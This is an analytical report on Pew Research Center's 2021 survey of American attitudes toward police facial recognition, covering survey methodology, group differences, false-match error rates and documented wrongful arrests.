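# Pew's 2022 survey on police use of facial recognition

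## How Pew asked Americans about police facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces. Police in the United States use it, and in November 2021 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked a national sample of adults for their views on this use. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reported the results in March 2022. Of the adults surveyed, 46% said widespread use by police was a good idea for society, 27% said it was a bad idea and 27% were not sure. How reliable these figures are depends on who answered and on what they had read on the screen just beforehand.

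### What police do with the technology

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. One is a facial recognition search, in which an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a store's security camera. The software compares that face with a database and returns the most similar faces as possible matches, which officers can then follow up. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) of Northern California describes a small-scale example in *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots*. It compared every state legislator with 25,000 public arrest photos, modeling the test on known police practice, and the software linked 26 legislators to the wrong person. The picture used in a search doesn't have to show the suspect. VentureBeat, drawing on work by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, reported that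 police had used composite sketches and photos of celebrities who looked like the person they wanted.

Police can use live scanning without a crime to investigate. Cameras capture everyone who passes and the software checks each face as it appears, so most of the people scanned aren't suspected of anything. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Society + Tech initiative leads lively talk on privacy, surveillance* that some cities have given police access to large networks that scan faces constantly. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, prohibits the practice.

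Nobody has a full count of the police agencies that use either method, according to the policing chapter of Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*. The chapter cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and reported in July 2021 that 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers had used facial recognition in some form. By 2016, half of American adults were already in facial recognition databases, according to a Georgetown Law study.

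### Who made the survey, and why

Pew's researchers picked police facial recognition because of the debate over police reform, which had become much more intense after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed. The survey also covered five other technologies: social media algorithms that look for false information, driverless cars, brain chips, gene editing for babies and robotic exoskeletons. Rainie and colleagues introduced each topic with a short description, which they call a vignette, so that people would have a specific use in mind when they answered.

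Four people signed the report: Lee Rainie, director of internet and technology research; Cary Funk, director of science and society research; and two associate directors, Monica Anderson and Alec Tyson. Eight more researchers worked on it. Funk is a social psychologist who began in election polling at CBS News and later ran Virginia Commonwealth University's national surveys on science and biotechnology. She has since left Pew, and the Aspen Institute's *Cary Funk, Ph.D* lists her as senior advisor to its Science & Society Program. Rainie said in the press release that people do not make blanket judgments about AI and that "they're really judging each application on its own terms," as quoted in Retail Customer Experience's *Americans more concerned than excited about AI tech* (2022).

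While drafting the questionnaire, the team also talked to nine outside experts. They included Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, but no one from a police department. Most of the others were bioethicists, computer scientists or engineers, which fits a survey that also covered brain chips and exoskeletons.

### The sample and the random split

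For surveys like this one, Pew uses a standing group, the American Trends Panel, whose members answer its questionnaires online. Since 2018 Pew has recruited new members by mail. It writes to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday in each to complete an online survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. From 2020 Pew also sent a paper questionnaire and $5 to households that had not responded. It gives members who have no internet at home a tablet and a wireless connection, and members can answer in English or Spanish. About a quarter of the members active in 2021 had joined through random telephone surveys between 2014 and 2017.

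The facial recognition questions were part of the panel's Wave 99 survey, which ran from November 1 to 7, 2021. Pew invited all 11,492 active members and offered them $5 to $20 each, with more for people from groups that seldom answer surveys. It dropped 19 people whose answers showed signs of carelessness, such as always choosing the first option. That left 10,260 respondents, or 89% of those invited.

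The 89% sounds better than it is, because it starts from people who had already agreed to take surveys. Going back to the first letter or phone call, Rainie and colleagues give four rates. Some 12% of the people Pew originally approached answered the recruitment survey, 69% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, 42% of the joiners were still active in November 2021, and 89% of these completed Wave 99. Multiplied together:

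0.12 × 0.69 × 0.42 × 0.89 ≈ 0.03

The respondents make up about 3% of the people Pew set out to reach. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the 3% think like the other 97%. Pew tries to make the sample more representative by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being selected. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the adult population on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, party, religion, voter registration, volunteering and internet use, and it trims the largest and smallest weights.

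That long list includes volunteering, which makes sense because people who volunteer may also be more willing to fill in questionnaires. But it includes nothing about privacy or trust in the police. People who hate the idea of being tracked might well throw away a letter from a polling organization. If such people are rarer in the panel than in the country, Pew's figures would make the public look somewhat more relaxed about facial recognition than it is. We can't check this from the published results, but any such effect is probably modest.

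To keep the questionnaire short enough, Pew randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms. The form on the three AI topics went to 5,153 people, and the form on brain chips, gene editing and exoskeletons went to 5,107. Every facial recognition result is therefore based on 5,153 people. News coverage tended to omit this. NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars*, for instance, gave the 46% alongside a total of 10,260 adults without mentioning the split.

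Because the assignment was random, halving the sample does not bias the results, but it does make them less precise. The full survey had only 356 Asian American respondents, all of whom answered in English, and half of that was too few for Pew to report separate figures for Asian adults on any of the police questions. Their answers still count toward the national totals.

### Margins of error, and how to test a gap

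The margin of error is the range around a percentage that sampling chance alone would produce, at 95% confidence. Pew calculated the margins for its half-samples from the smaller half, so the actual margins may be slightly narrower.

| Group | Respondents in a half sample (at least) | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,107 | ±2.3 |
| White | 3,562 | ±2.6 |
| Black | 402 | ±7.2 |
| Hispanic | 724 | ±7.1 |
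| Ages 18–29 | 438 | ±7.2 |
| Ages 65 and over | 1,521 | ±3.7 |
| Republicans | 2,424 | ±3.3 |
| Democrats | 2,553 | ±3.2 |

White and Black adults here are people of one race who are not Hispanic, while Hispanic adults may be of any race. Each party group includes independents who lean toward that party.

These margins are wider than the sample sizes alone would produce. A simple random sample of 402 people would have a margin of about 4.9 points, while the 7.2-point margin for Black adults is what a simple random sample of about 185 would have. The difference comes mostly from weighting, because the more unequally a pollster counts people's answers, the less precision each additional respondent adds. Weighting also explains why 724 Hispanic respondents give hardly more precision than 402 Black respondents.

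Much of the interest in the survey lies in differences between groups, and a difference has a margin of its own. Each group's figure could be off, in either direction, and the two errors are independent of each other. It would be too strict to add the margins together, since that assumes both figures missed by the maximum in opposite directions. With independent errors it is the squares that add:

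margin of the gap = √(first margin² + second margin²)

For Black and White adults that is √(7.2² + 2.6²) = √58.6, or about 7.7 points. Suppose 50% of Black adults and 44% of White adults had given some answer. The gap of 6 points would fall short of 7.7, and chance could easily account for it. A gap of 12 points would be safe. The same sum gives these thresholds for the other comparisons:

- Black and Hispanic adults: 10.1 points
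- White and Hispanic adults: 7.6 points
- Republicans and Democrats: 4.6 points
- ages 18–29 and ages 65 and over: 8.1 points

The thresholds apply to shares near 50%, where sampling error is largest. The error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share giving the answer. When both groups are near 20%, the error is four-fifths of its maximum, so the Black–White threshold falls to about 6.1 points. Near 10%, the error is three-fifths of its maximum and the threshold is about 4.6 points. These lower thresholds matter for questions where Pew reports the share who thought something would "definitely" happen, because those shares are often small.

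The rule gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. Pew asked respondents about more than two dozen separate items on facial recognition, so among all the possible comparisons, a few gaps just over the line will be due to chance. The rule also covers only sampling error. Pew warns that question wording can introduce other errors, which a larger sample won't fix.

### What respondents read first

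Pew began the police section by telling respondents, in two sentences, that facial recognition can identify someone from a photo, a video or a live view of their face, and that police could use it to look for possible offenders or watch crowds in public places. It next asked how much they had heard about the subject, and then whether "widespread use" by police would be a good or bad idea for society.

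The text before the question described both searching for a suspect and scanning a crowd live, but the question allowed only one answer for both. Respondents who approved of the first and strongly objected to the second had to combine those views into one answer or choose "not sure." The word "widespread" was also ambiguous, since it could mean more police departments, more cameras or more searches. The question concerned a future in which use had spread, so respondents didn't have to give an opinion of police practice in 2021.

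One objection is that people with so little information will answer from a general feeling about the police. Pew had asked a broad question before, and Smith (2019) reported in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement ...* that a majority trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. A March 2019 poll of 800 likely California voters produced a very different result. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, had commissioned it, as the law firm Severson & Werson noted. According to David Binder Research's *California Statewide Survey*, 82% disagreed that the government should be able to use biometric information to track people, and 65% of all respondents disagreed strongly. Even among Republicans, 78% disagreed.

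But that question was pointed too. It described a power to "track who you are and where you go," which made the respondent the target, and it mentioned neither the police nor any crime they might be trying to solve. Wording that favors the technology gets the opposite result. HeySoCal's *75% of Californians see facial recognition technology as beneficial for law enforcement* (2022) reports that 75% of the 806 California residents in a Zogby Analytics survey saw police use of facial recognition as appropriate and beneficial. The two polls differ in date and in whom they covered, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large reversal, so most of it must come from what the pollsters asked.

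Pew's wording is somewhere between these and calmer than either, but it is not quite neutral, because both uses it names are things police might want to do and it doesn't mention mistakes. A better defense of the survey is that Pew also asked more specific questions. It asked whether each of six things would happen if use became widespread, including more false arrests, faster solving of crimes and closer monitoring of Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. It also asked whether a match should be enough for an arrest, and about scanning people at protests, at the entrance to large events and on the street. Finally, it asked about three safeguards: training officers in how the systems go wrong, public notice of scanning, and a right for people without criminal records to opt out of the databases.

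All of this came after the broad question, so none of it could have affected the 46% figure. That order was reasonable, since listing possible harms first would have lowered the figure and listing benefits first would have raised it. But every respondent had earlier rated how well the designers of AI programs take account of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults, which may have led some people to think about race before they reached the questions about police.

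The specific questions also covered only live scanning, in three places. Pew never asked whether police should be allowed to search a database with a photo of a suspect, which is the use respondents read about first and the one in the ACLU's test on the legislators.

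## Support for police use, and the conditions people attached

Police facial recognition had the most support of the six technologies in the survey. 46% called it a good idea, compared with 38% for the social media algorithms, 26% for driverless cars and 13% for brain chips. But 46% isn't a majority, and another 27% were not sure. If all of those who were unsure had opposed it, opponents would have outnumbered supporters by 54% to 46%.

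People were more willing to accept facial recognition when its purpose was security, and police use fits that pattern. Their support for police use doesn't seem to come from a general liking for the technology. Rainie and colleagues asked the same people about four uses outside policing. About half favored stores using it to confirm a cardholder's identity at checkout (53%) or apartment buildings using it to track who comes and goes (51%). Only 30% favored employers using it to track attendance, while 48% were opposed. Support was lowest for social media sites automatically identifying people in photos, with 19% in favor and 57% opposed.

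### Age, education, party and race

| Group | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Ages 18–29 | 35% | 42% | 22% |
| Ages 30–49 | 43% | 30% | 26% |
| Ages 50–64 | 50% | 21% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| High school or less | 52% | 19% | 28% |
| Some college | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| College graduates | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Postgraduates | 41% | 31% | 26% |
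| Republicans | 48% | 25% | 26% |
| Democrats | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| White | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Black | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Hispanic | 48% | 26% | 26% |

Views differed most by age. The share who called police use a good idea was 19 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, and the share who called it a bad idea was 26 points lower. Sampling error would explain a gap of only about 8 points. Adults under 30 were the only group in which opponents outnumbered supporters, though the 7-point lead could be due to chance because the group included only a few hundred people.

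Support also varied by education. Among people with a high school diploma or less, 52% called police use a good idea and 19% called it a bad idea, while college graduates were close to evenly split. The share answering "good idea" differed by 12 points between the two groups, twice what sampling error would explain.

Republicans were 5 points more likely than Democrats to call police use a good idea, just above the 4.6-point threshold for statistical significance. Because Pew rounds its percentages, the unrounded gap could be above or below that threshold. Even if the difference is real, it is small for a question about the police. By comparison, Republicans were about 30 points more likely than Democrats to call the social media algorithms in the survey a bad idea.

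Black adults were 7 points less likely than White adults to say "good idea," which is just within the 7.7 points that chance could produce. The survey had so few Black respondents that the true gap could be anything from zero to almost 15 points, so the result doesn't show that the two groups agreed. Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* reasonably treats the 40/30/30 split as a lack of consensus among Black adults.

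### What people had heard

Among adults, 21% had heard or read a lot about police use of facial recognition, 58% a little and 20% nothing at all. The last column below shows the share in favor, excluding those who were not sure.

| Had heard | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure | In favor, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 47% | 40% | 13% | 54% |
| A little | 47% | 27% | 27% | 64% |
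| Nothing | 41% | 16% | 42% | 72% |

The people who had heard the most were much more likely to be opposed and much less likely to be unsure, but no less likely to be in favor. Pew gives no margins of error for these groups. If weighting reduces their precision as much as it does for the half sample overall, a gap between the top and bottom rows would need to be about 7 points to be reliable. The 6-point difference in "good idea" falls short of that, while the 24-point difference in "bad idea" far exceeds it.

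The table can't show that people turn against the technology as they learn about it, because Pew asked each person only once, and people who had heard a lot may have differed from the others to begin with. Age and education are likely differences. In Smith's Pew survey of June 2019, 29% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about facial recognition, compared with 20% of those 65 and over. The figure was 28% for college graduates and 19% for people with a high school diploma or less. Young and college-educated adults were also more skeptical in 2021.

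However, this probably explains only a small part of the pattern. People under 30 were the only age group in which at least 40% were opposed, so age alone could produce that figure only if nearly everyone who had heard a lot was under 30. No education group reached 40%.

A stronger rival explanation is that the opinion came first. People who already distrust the police or hate being watched have more reason to read about facial recognition and to remember what they read. Pew also asked only how much people had heard, not whether they had heard about a wrongful arrest or a kidnapper being caught.

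Smith also found that in 2019, 40% of those who had heard a lot about facial recognition thought it was very effective at identifying people, compared with 18% of those who had heard a little. If that was still true in 2021, some of the informed opponents may have objected because they expected the technology to work, rather than because they had learned about its mistakes. Hearing about a technology does not always go with opposing it. Among people who had heard at least a little about robotic exoskeletons, 48% called them a good idea and 23% a bad one.

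Pollsters could separate these explanations with an experiment. They would give a random half of respondents some facts about police use and compare their answers with the other half's, whereas Pew gave everyone the same two sentences.

### Benefits without less crime

Most respondents thought widespread use of facial recognition would help police find more missing persons (78%) and solve crimes more quickly and efficiently (74%). They were evenly divided on whether it would improve crowd control, with 49% expecting it to and 50% not.

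Most people who expected these benefits thought they were probable rather than definite. While 21% said police would definitely find more missing persons, 57% said they probably would. For solving crimes faster, the figures were 18% and 55%. Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to say police would definitely solve crimes faster (28% versus 15%).

When Pew asked what would happen to crime in the United States, though, 57% said it would stay about the same, 33% expected it to fall and 8% expected it to rise. People can expect police to solve crimes faster and find more missing people without expecting less crime. Finding a missing person may not involve a crime, and solving crimes faster reduces crime only if the prospect of being identified deters people or if police catch repeat offenders before they offend again. This would also have to happen often enough to change the national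 figure.

The answers also show that many people supported police use for reasons other than lower crime. More people called it a good idea (46%) than expected crime to fall (33%). Even if everyone who expected this drop also supported police use, 13% of adults supported it without expecting less crime, which is more than a quarter of all supporters. The true share is probably higher, since some people who expected crime to fall will have objected for other reasons. The answers about crime are forecasts rather than evidence of the technology's effect, and nearly eight in ten of the people making them had heard little or nothing about the subject.

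### Three safeguards

Respondents could say that each of the three safeguards would make police use more acceptable, less acceptable or neither.

| Condition | More acceptable | No difference | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers first learn how the systems can misidentify people | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| The public is told which events and spaces police scan | 53% | 28% | 18% |
| People without criminal records can opt out of the databases | 45% | 28% | 26% |

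Of the three conditions Pew asked about, those that would restrict the police more were less popular. Training would leave police free to search and scan as before, public notice would stop them from using the technology in secret, and an opt-out could remove much of the population from the databases. A search can't find someone who isn't in the database, which may be why a quarter of adults said an opt-out would make police use less acceptable. Pew didn't ask for reasons, though, and three conditions are too few to establish a rule.

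Both supporters and strong opponents of facial recognition could say that training officers would make police use of it more acceptable, and the opponents could still want it banned. So the 64% who gave that answer doesn't measure how many people would support police use if officers were trained.

Black adults were less likely than White or Hispanic adults to say any of the three would help. For the opt-out, the figures were 35% of Black adults, 45% of White adults and 47% of Hispanic adults. The gaps between Black adults and the other two groups are larger than sampling error would explain, unlike the Black–White gap on the main question.

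One plausible reason is that training and public notice rely on the police to carry them out properly, so they offer little to someone who doubts that the police will. Another is that the opt-out excluded anyone with a criminal record, which makes it less useful to people who have one or whose relatives do. A police department that adopts these measures to win public confidence should expect the smallest gains among Black residents.

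### Who should set the rules

About half of adults thought police departments (51%) and federal agencies (49%) should have a major role in setting standards for police use. Fewer said this of the companies that develop the technology (41%) or of ordinary people (40%). Few wanted to exclude any of these groups entirely. Only 11% would give police departments no role, and 21% would give ordinary people none. Pew didn't offer state legislatures, city councils or courts as options. This omission matters because local governments such as King County's have set binding limits on what police may do.

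On police use of facial recognition, 61% of Democrats wanted a major role for federal agencies, compared with 35% of Republicans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want to leave the matter to police departments (56% to 45%).

The same division appeared when Pew asked whether people worried more that government would go too far in regulating police use or that it wouldn't go far enough. Nationally, 47% worried more about too much regulation and 51% about too little. But 59% of Republicans worried more about too much regulation, compared with 36% of Democrats. The question had no option for people who worried about neither, so some of the 47% may have had no strong objection to regulation.

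Republicans and Democrats differed by 5 points over the technology but by 23 points over regulating it. Most of the larger gap probably reflects people's general views of government regulation rather than their views of facial recognition. Rainie and colleagues asked about regulating all six technologies and found a party split each time. On exoskeletons for manual workers, 67% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats feared that government would go too far. On gene editing for babies, the figures were 62% and 35%. Both gaps are wider than the one on police facial recognition, though neither technology has anything to do with the police.

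### Polls before and since

Pew has asked about related subjects in other years. In June 2019, Smith found that 56% of adults trusted law enforcement agencies to use facial recognition responsibly, including 65% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025, 61% said AI should play at least a small role in identifying suspects in a crime. With the 46% from 2021 placed between those two figures, support seems to fall by 10 points and then rise by 15.

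These figures are not directly comparable because each comes from a different question. The 2019 question was about trust in the people using the technology, not whether its use would be good for society. The 2025 question mentioned neither the police nor facial recognition, and "AI" could have meant software that sorts through phone records or tip lines. Support in 2025 also included people who wanted AI to have only a small role in identifying suspects. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), only 23% wanted it to have a big role, while 38% wanted a small one, 22% wanted none and 17% were not sure.

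The answer options also differed. In 2021, 27% of respondents chose "not sure," an option the 2019 trust question did not offer. Pew also put the 2019 question only to people who had heard of facial recognition. Of these, 65% trusted the police and 34% did not. Smith recalculated the result as a share of all adults, which lowered the 65% to 56%. Among people who took a side, the favorable share was 66% in 2019, 63% in 2021 and 73% in 2025. By this measure, the fall from 2019 to 2021 was 3 points rather than 10, so most of the 10-point fall came from the way Pew asked and counted.

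The choice of question can also change the gaps between groups. In 2019, 61% of White adults and 43% of Black adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, a gap of 18 points, and the gap between the parties was 14 points. Both are much wider than the gaps on the 2021 question. A simpler explanation than a change in opinion is that the 2019 question was about trusting the police, which divides Americans by race and party whatever equipment the police use, though opinion may have shifted by 2021. The age gap was large both times. In 2019, 67% of people 65 and over trusted the police with the technology, compared with 49% of those under 30.

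Pew can track views of AI in general because it has asked almost the same question every year since 2021. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 (38%) and August 2023 (52%). Pew simplified the wording after 2021, but that can't explain the rise, because the first result with the new wording was only one point higher than the last with the old.

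The closest recent evidence suggests that support for police facial recognition rose even as this concern grew. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) compares polls of about 2,000 registered voters each, taken in June 2019 and August 2025. Support for facial recognition in general rose from 42% to 48%, a small but statistically clear increase. In the 2025 poll, a majority also approved of law enforcement using it.

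Morning Consult found that Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to support facial recognition in 2025, up from 6 points in 2019, so Pew's borderline party gap may since have become a clear one. Young people were among those whose support grew most, which brought them closer to older voters. If the same has happened with police use, the age gap in Pew's survey is now out of date. But Morning Consult's trend covers every use of the technology, including unlocking a phone, and leaves out adults who aren't registered to vote.

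People have been less supportive of police using license plate readers, cameras that record passing cars, than of police using facial recognition. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found that a majority of Americans opposed police use of Flock's cameras, after news stories about officers misusing them. In a survey reported in Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026), 54% of respondents opposed the readers, but nearly 60% favored keeping existing programs, and many said that more safeguards would increase their support. Some people evidently object to a technology in principle but still don't want their own police to give it up. Pew asked about a future of widespread use, so its survey couldn't measure that distinction.

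## False arrests: what people expected and what has been documented

Among Pew's respondents, 53% expected widespread police use of facial recognition to lead to more false arrests, and 45% did not. Only 16% said police would "definitely" make more false arrests, while about 37% said "probably." Rainie and colleagues found that Black adults were the most likely to say "definitely," at 28%, compared with 19% of Hispanic adults and 11% of White adults.

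The gaps between White adults and the other two groups are too large for sampling error to explain. With shares this small, chance could produce a Black–White gap of up to about 6.7 points, and the actual gap is 17. The Hispanic–White gap is 8 points, also more than the roughly 5.8 that chance could produce. The 9-point gap between Black and Hispanic adults is less certain, because chance could produce a gap of about 8.5 points, and Pew's rounding could account for the difference between 8.5 and 9.

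Pew didn't define "false arrest." In law the term usually means an arrest without adequate grounds, but most respondents probably took it to mean the arrest of someone who did not commit the crime. Such arrests could increase even if policing improved overall, since a department that identifies more suspects will arrest more people, some of them innocent. At least 27% of respondents must have expected both faster crime-solving and more false arrests, since 74% expected the first and 53% expected the second.

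### Is a match enough for an arrest?

Pew also asked whether a facial recognition result should be enough for police to arrest someone, "even if there was a small chance the program was wrong." Seven in ten said no and 27% said yes. About a third or fewer in each major racial or ethnic group said yes, and 74% of Black adults said no.

Even among adults who called police use a good idea, fewer than half (40%) thought a match was enough for an arrest, compared with 15% of those who called it a bad idea. About 18% of all adults both supported police use and thought a match was enough.

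The question described a program that "said that someone was involved in a crime," but facial recognition software only measures how much two faces look alike. Even a correct match shows only who is in the picture, and an officer still has to establish that this person committed the crime. The phrase "small chance" is also too favorable, because the chance that a particular match is wrong can be large. A more accurate description would probably have lowered the 27%.

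### How a search can point to the wrong person

The software scores each face in the database for its similarity to the police photo. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways of turning those scores into results. Police can set the system to return a fixed number of faces, such as the eight most similar, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are innocent. Or police can set a threshold, so that the system returns only faces that score above it, and sometimes none.

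A threshold helps only if it is high enough and officers keep to it. In an example Grother bases on software from Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, a search returns no leads at a threshold of 45 and two at 42. People also disagree about the right setting. In an ACLU test, Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, recounts the exchange.

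Even a very low error rate can produce many wrong candidates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of one million faces would then produce about ten wrong candidates:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

This happens whether or not the culprit is in the database. If the culprit is there and the software finds them, one candidate in eleven is the right person. Otherwise all ten are innocent.

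Suppose a stricter threshold cuts this to one wrong candidate for every ten searches. Police who ran 1,000 searches would get about 100 wrong candidates. If the culprit was in the database half the time, and the software always found them, police would also get 500 right ones, so one candidate in six would be wrong. If the culprit was there only one time in ten, police would get just 100 right ones, so half the candidates would be wrong. The software is equally accurate in both cases. Pew's question did not distinguish between a small error rate per comparison and a small chance that a given match is wrong.

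With good photographs, the best systems do far better than this. The Federation of American Scientists reports a NIST test in which a system used one mugshot to search 1.6 million others. It returned a wrong person about once in 300 searches and missed the right one about once in 2,000. But police often have only a still from a security camera, and Grother shows that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores for photos of different people. Nobody knows the error rate for such searches, because researchers lack large collections of poor-quality photos of known people.

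An officer then compares the candidates with the photo. This is a limited safeguard, because the software tends to fail on difficult pictures, which people also get wrong. Next, detectives may put the chosen candidate in a photo lineup. The software has searched a huge database for someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit's face may well pick the same person. The lineup then seems to confirm the match, but both depend on the same resemblance. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that such follow-up steps can make a false match more dangerous.

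### The known cases

When Pew published its survey in March 2022, the public knew of about three wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false facial recognition matches. Police had arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, and Michael Oliver and Robert Williams in Detroit, all of whom are Black men.

By November 2026 at least 15 wrongful arrests were known. Yu and Wessler list 14 in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Both are lawyers at the ACLU, which represents several of the people on the list. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes another, the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who went to jail in Kentucky in 2024 over a bad check. Counts vary by source, and the Federation of American Scientists knew of only nine in March 2026.

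Cases can take years to become public. The table compares the number of cases known at various times with the number that had already happened by then, based on the 15 cases known now. The earlier totals come from the ACLU for 2023, Wessler for 2024, OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) for January 2025 and Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* for August 2025.

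| Date | Publicly known | Had already happened (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 3 | 5 |
| Mid-2023 | 6 | 8 |
| April 2024 | 7 | 9 |
| January 2025 | 8 | 12 |
| August 2025 | 10 | 14 |

The first six people known to have been falsely arrested were all Black, as were nine of the first ten. At least three of the 15 are White: Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, Angela Lipps of Tennessee and Robert Dillon of Florida. Yu and Wessler say that most are Black.

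In many of these cases, police could have found the mistake with simple checks. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police in Maryland, where she had never been, obtained warrants for her arrest over bank fraud. Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the fraud. Dillon told officers he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Lipps also spent about six months in jail, over a fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

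Other people who were arrested did not fit the suspect's description. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. In Parks's case, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Police often had a lineup identification as well as the software's match. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a witness picked out the person the software had found. In Dillon's case, one of those in dispute, McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, faults police for treating the software's candidate matches as grounds for arrest rather than as leads. Police reply that two witnesses had also picked Dillon from a group of similar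 photos, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. But if the software chose Dillon because he resembled the suspect, that resemblance makes the witnesses' choice much weaker evidence.

### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

Robert Williams's case was the first to become public. A security camera recorded a theft from a Detroit store in poor light, and software used by the Michigan State Police wrongly matched the footage to Williams's driver's license photo, according to StateScoop's *Facial recognition software tallies second wrongful arrest*. Detroit police had no eyewitness. They showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who then picked Williams from a set of photos. This added almost no evidence beyond the match, because the employee was comparing the same poor images with a man the software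 had already selected for his resemblance to the thief.

Police did not check Williams's alibi. In January 2020, about a year after the theft, officers handcuffed him on his front lawn in front of his wife and two daughters, aged two and five, according to the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*. The ACLU of Michigan says they held him for nearly 30 hours. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, later called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work."

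The ACLU sued on Williams's behalf in 2021, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. They also need other evidence before they put someone the software has found into a lineup. These rules go further than the city's 2019 policy, which already barred arrests based only on a match. That policy was in force in February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking even though she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the surveillance footage was not.

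Detroit police have since almost stopped using the technology. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but these figures don't show how many more crimes police would have solved if they had kept searching as often.

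### Error rates by group

NIST tests how often software confuses two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for race. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives results updated in March 2025, with each system's threshold set to produce about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

The Federation of American Scientists calculates that, across the ten most accurate systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. With the most accurate system, the false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

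The extreme figures are the least reliable, because NIST has fewer photos of narrowly defined groups and a few mislabeled ones can inflate the rate. The chief scientist of one facial recognition company told the Federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5, but his figure, unlike NIST's, is not independent. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says that top-ranked software now shows very small differences between groups. That is more accurate for missed matches, which vary relatively little, than for the false matches that can lead to wrongful arrests.

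Facial recognition has become much more accurate since Williams's arrest, but the relative gaps in error rates between groups have not always shrunk. The Federation found that some companies had reduced them within two or three years, while others had made no progress or got worse. A large ratio matters less when errors are very rare. Errors are more common with poor surveillance images, so the same ratio would mean many more false matches for some groups than for others.

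Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, which these figures only partly explain. That also depends on whose photos are in the databases and whom police search for.

### Rules against arrests on a match alone

In Pew's survey, 70% of respondents said a match was not enough evidence for an arrest, and several of the police departments involved in these cases already had policies consistent with that view. New York's and Orlando's policies both treat a match only as a lead. New York police still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a lineup. Orlando officers used facial recognition to find a decades-old mugshot of Beau Burgess, then put him in a lineup, where a hotel employee identified him. Prosecutors later dropped the Burgess case, as Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* recounts.

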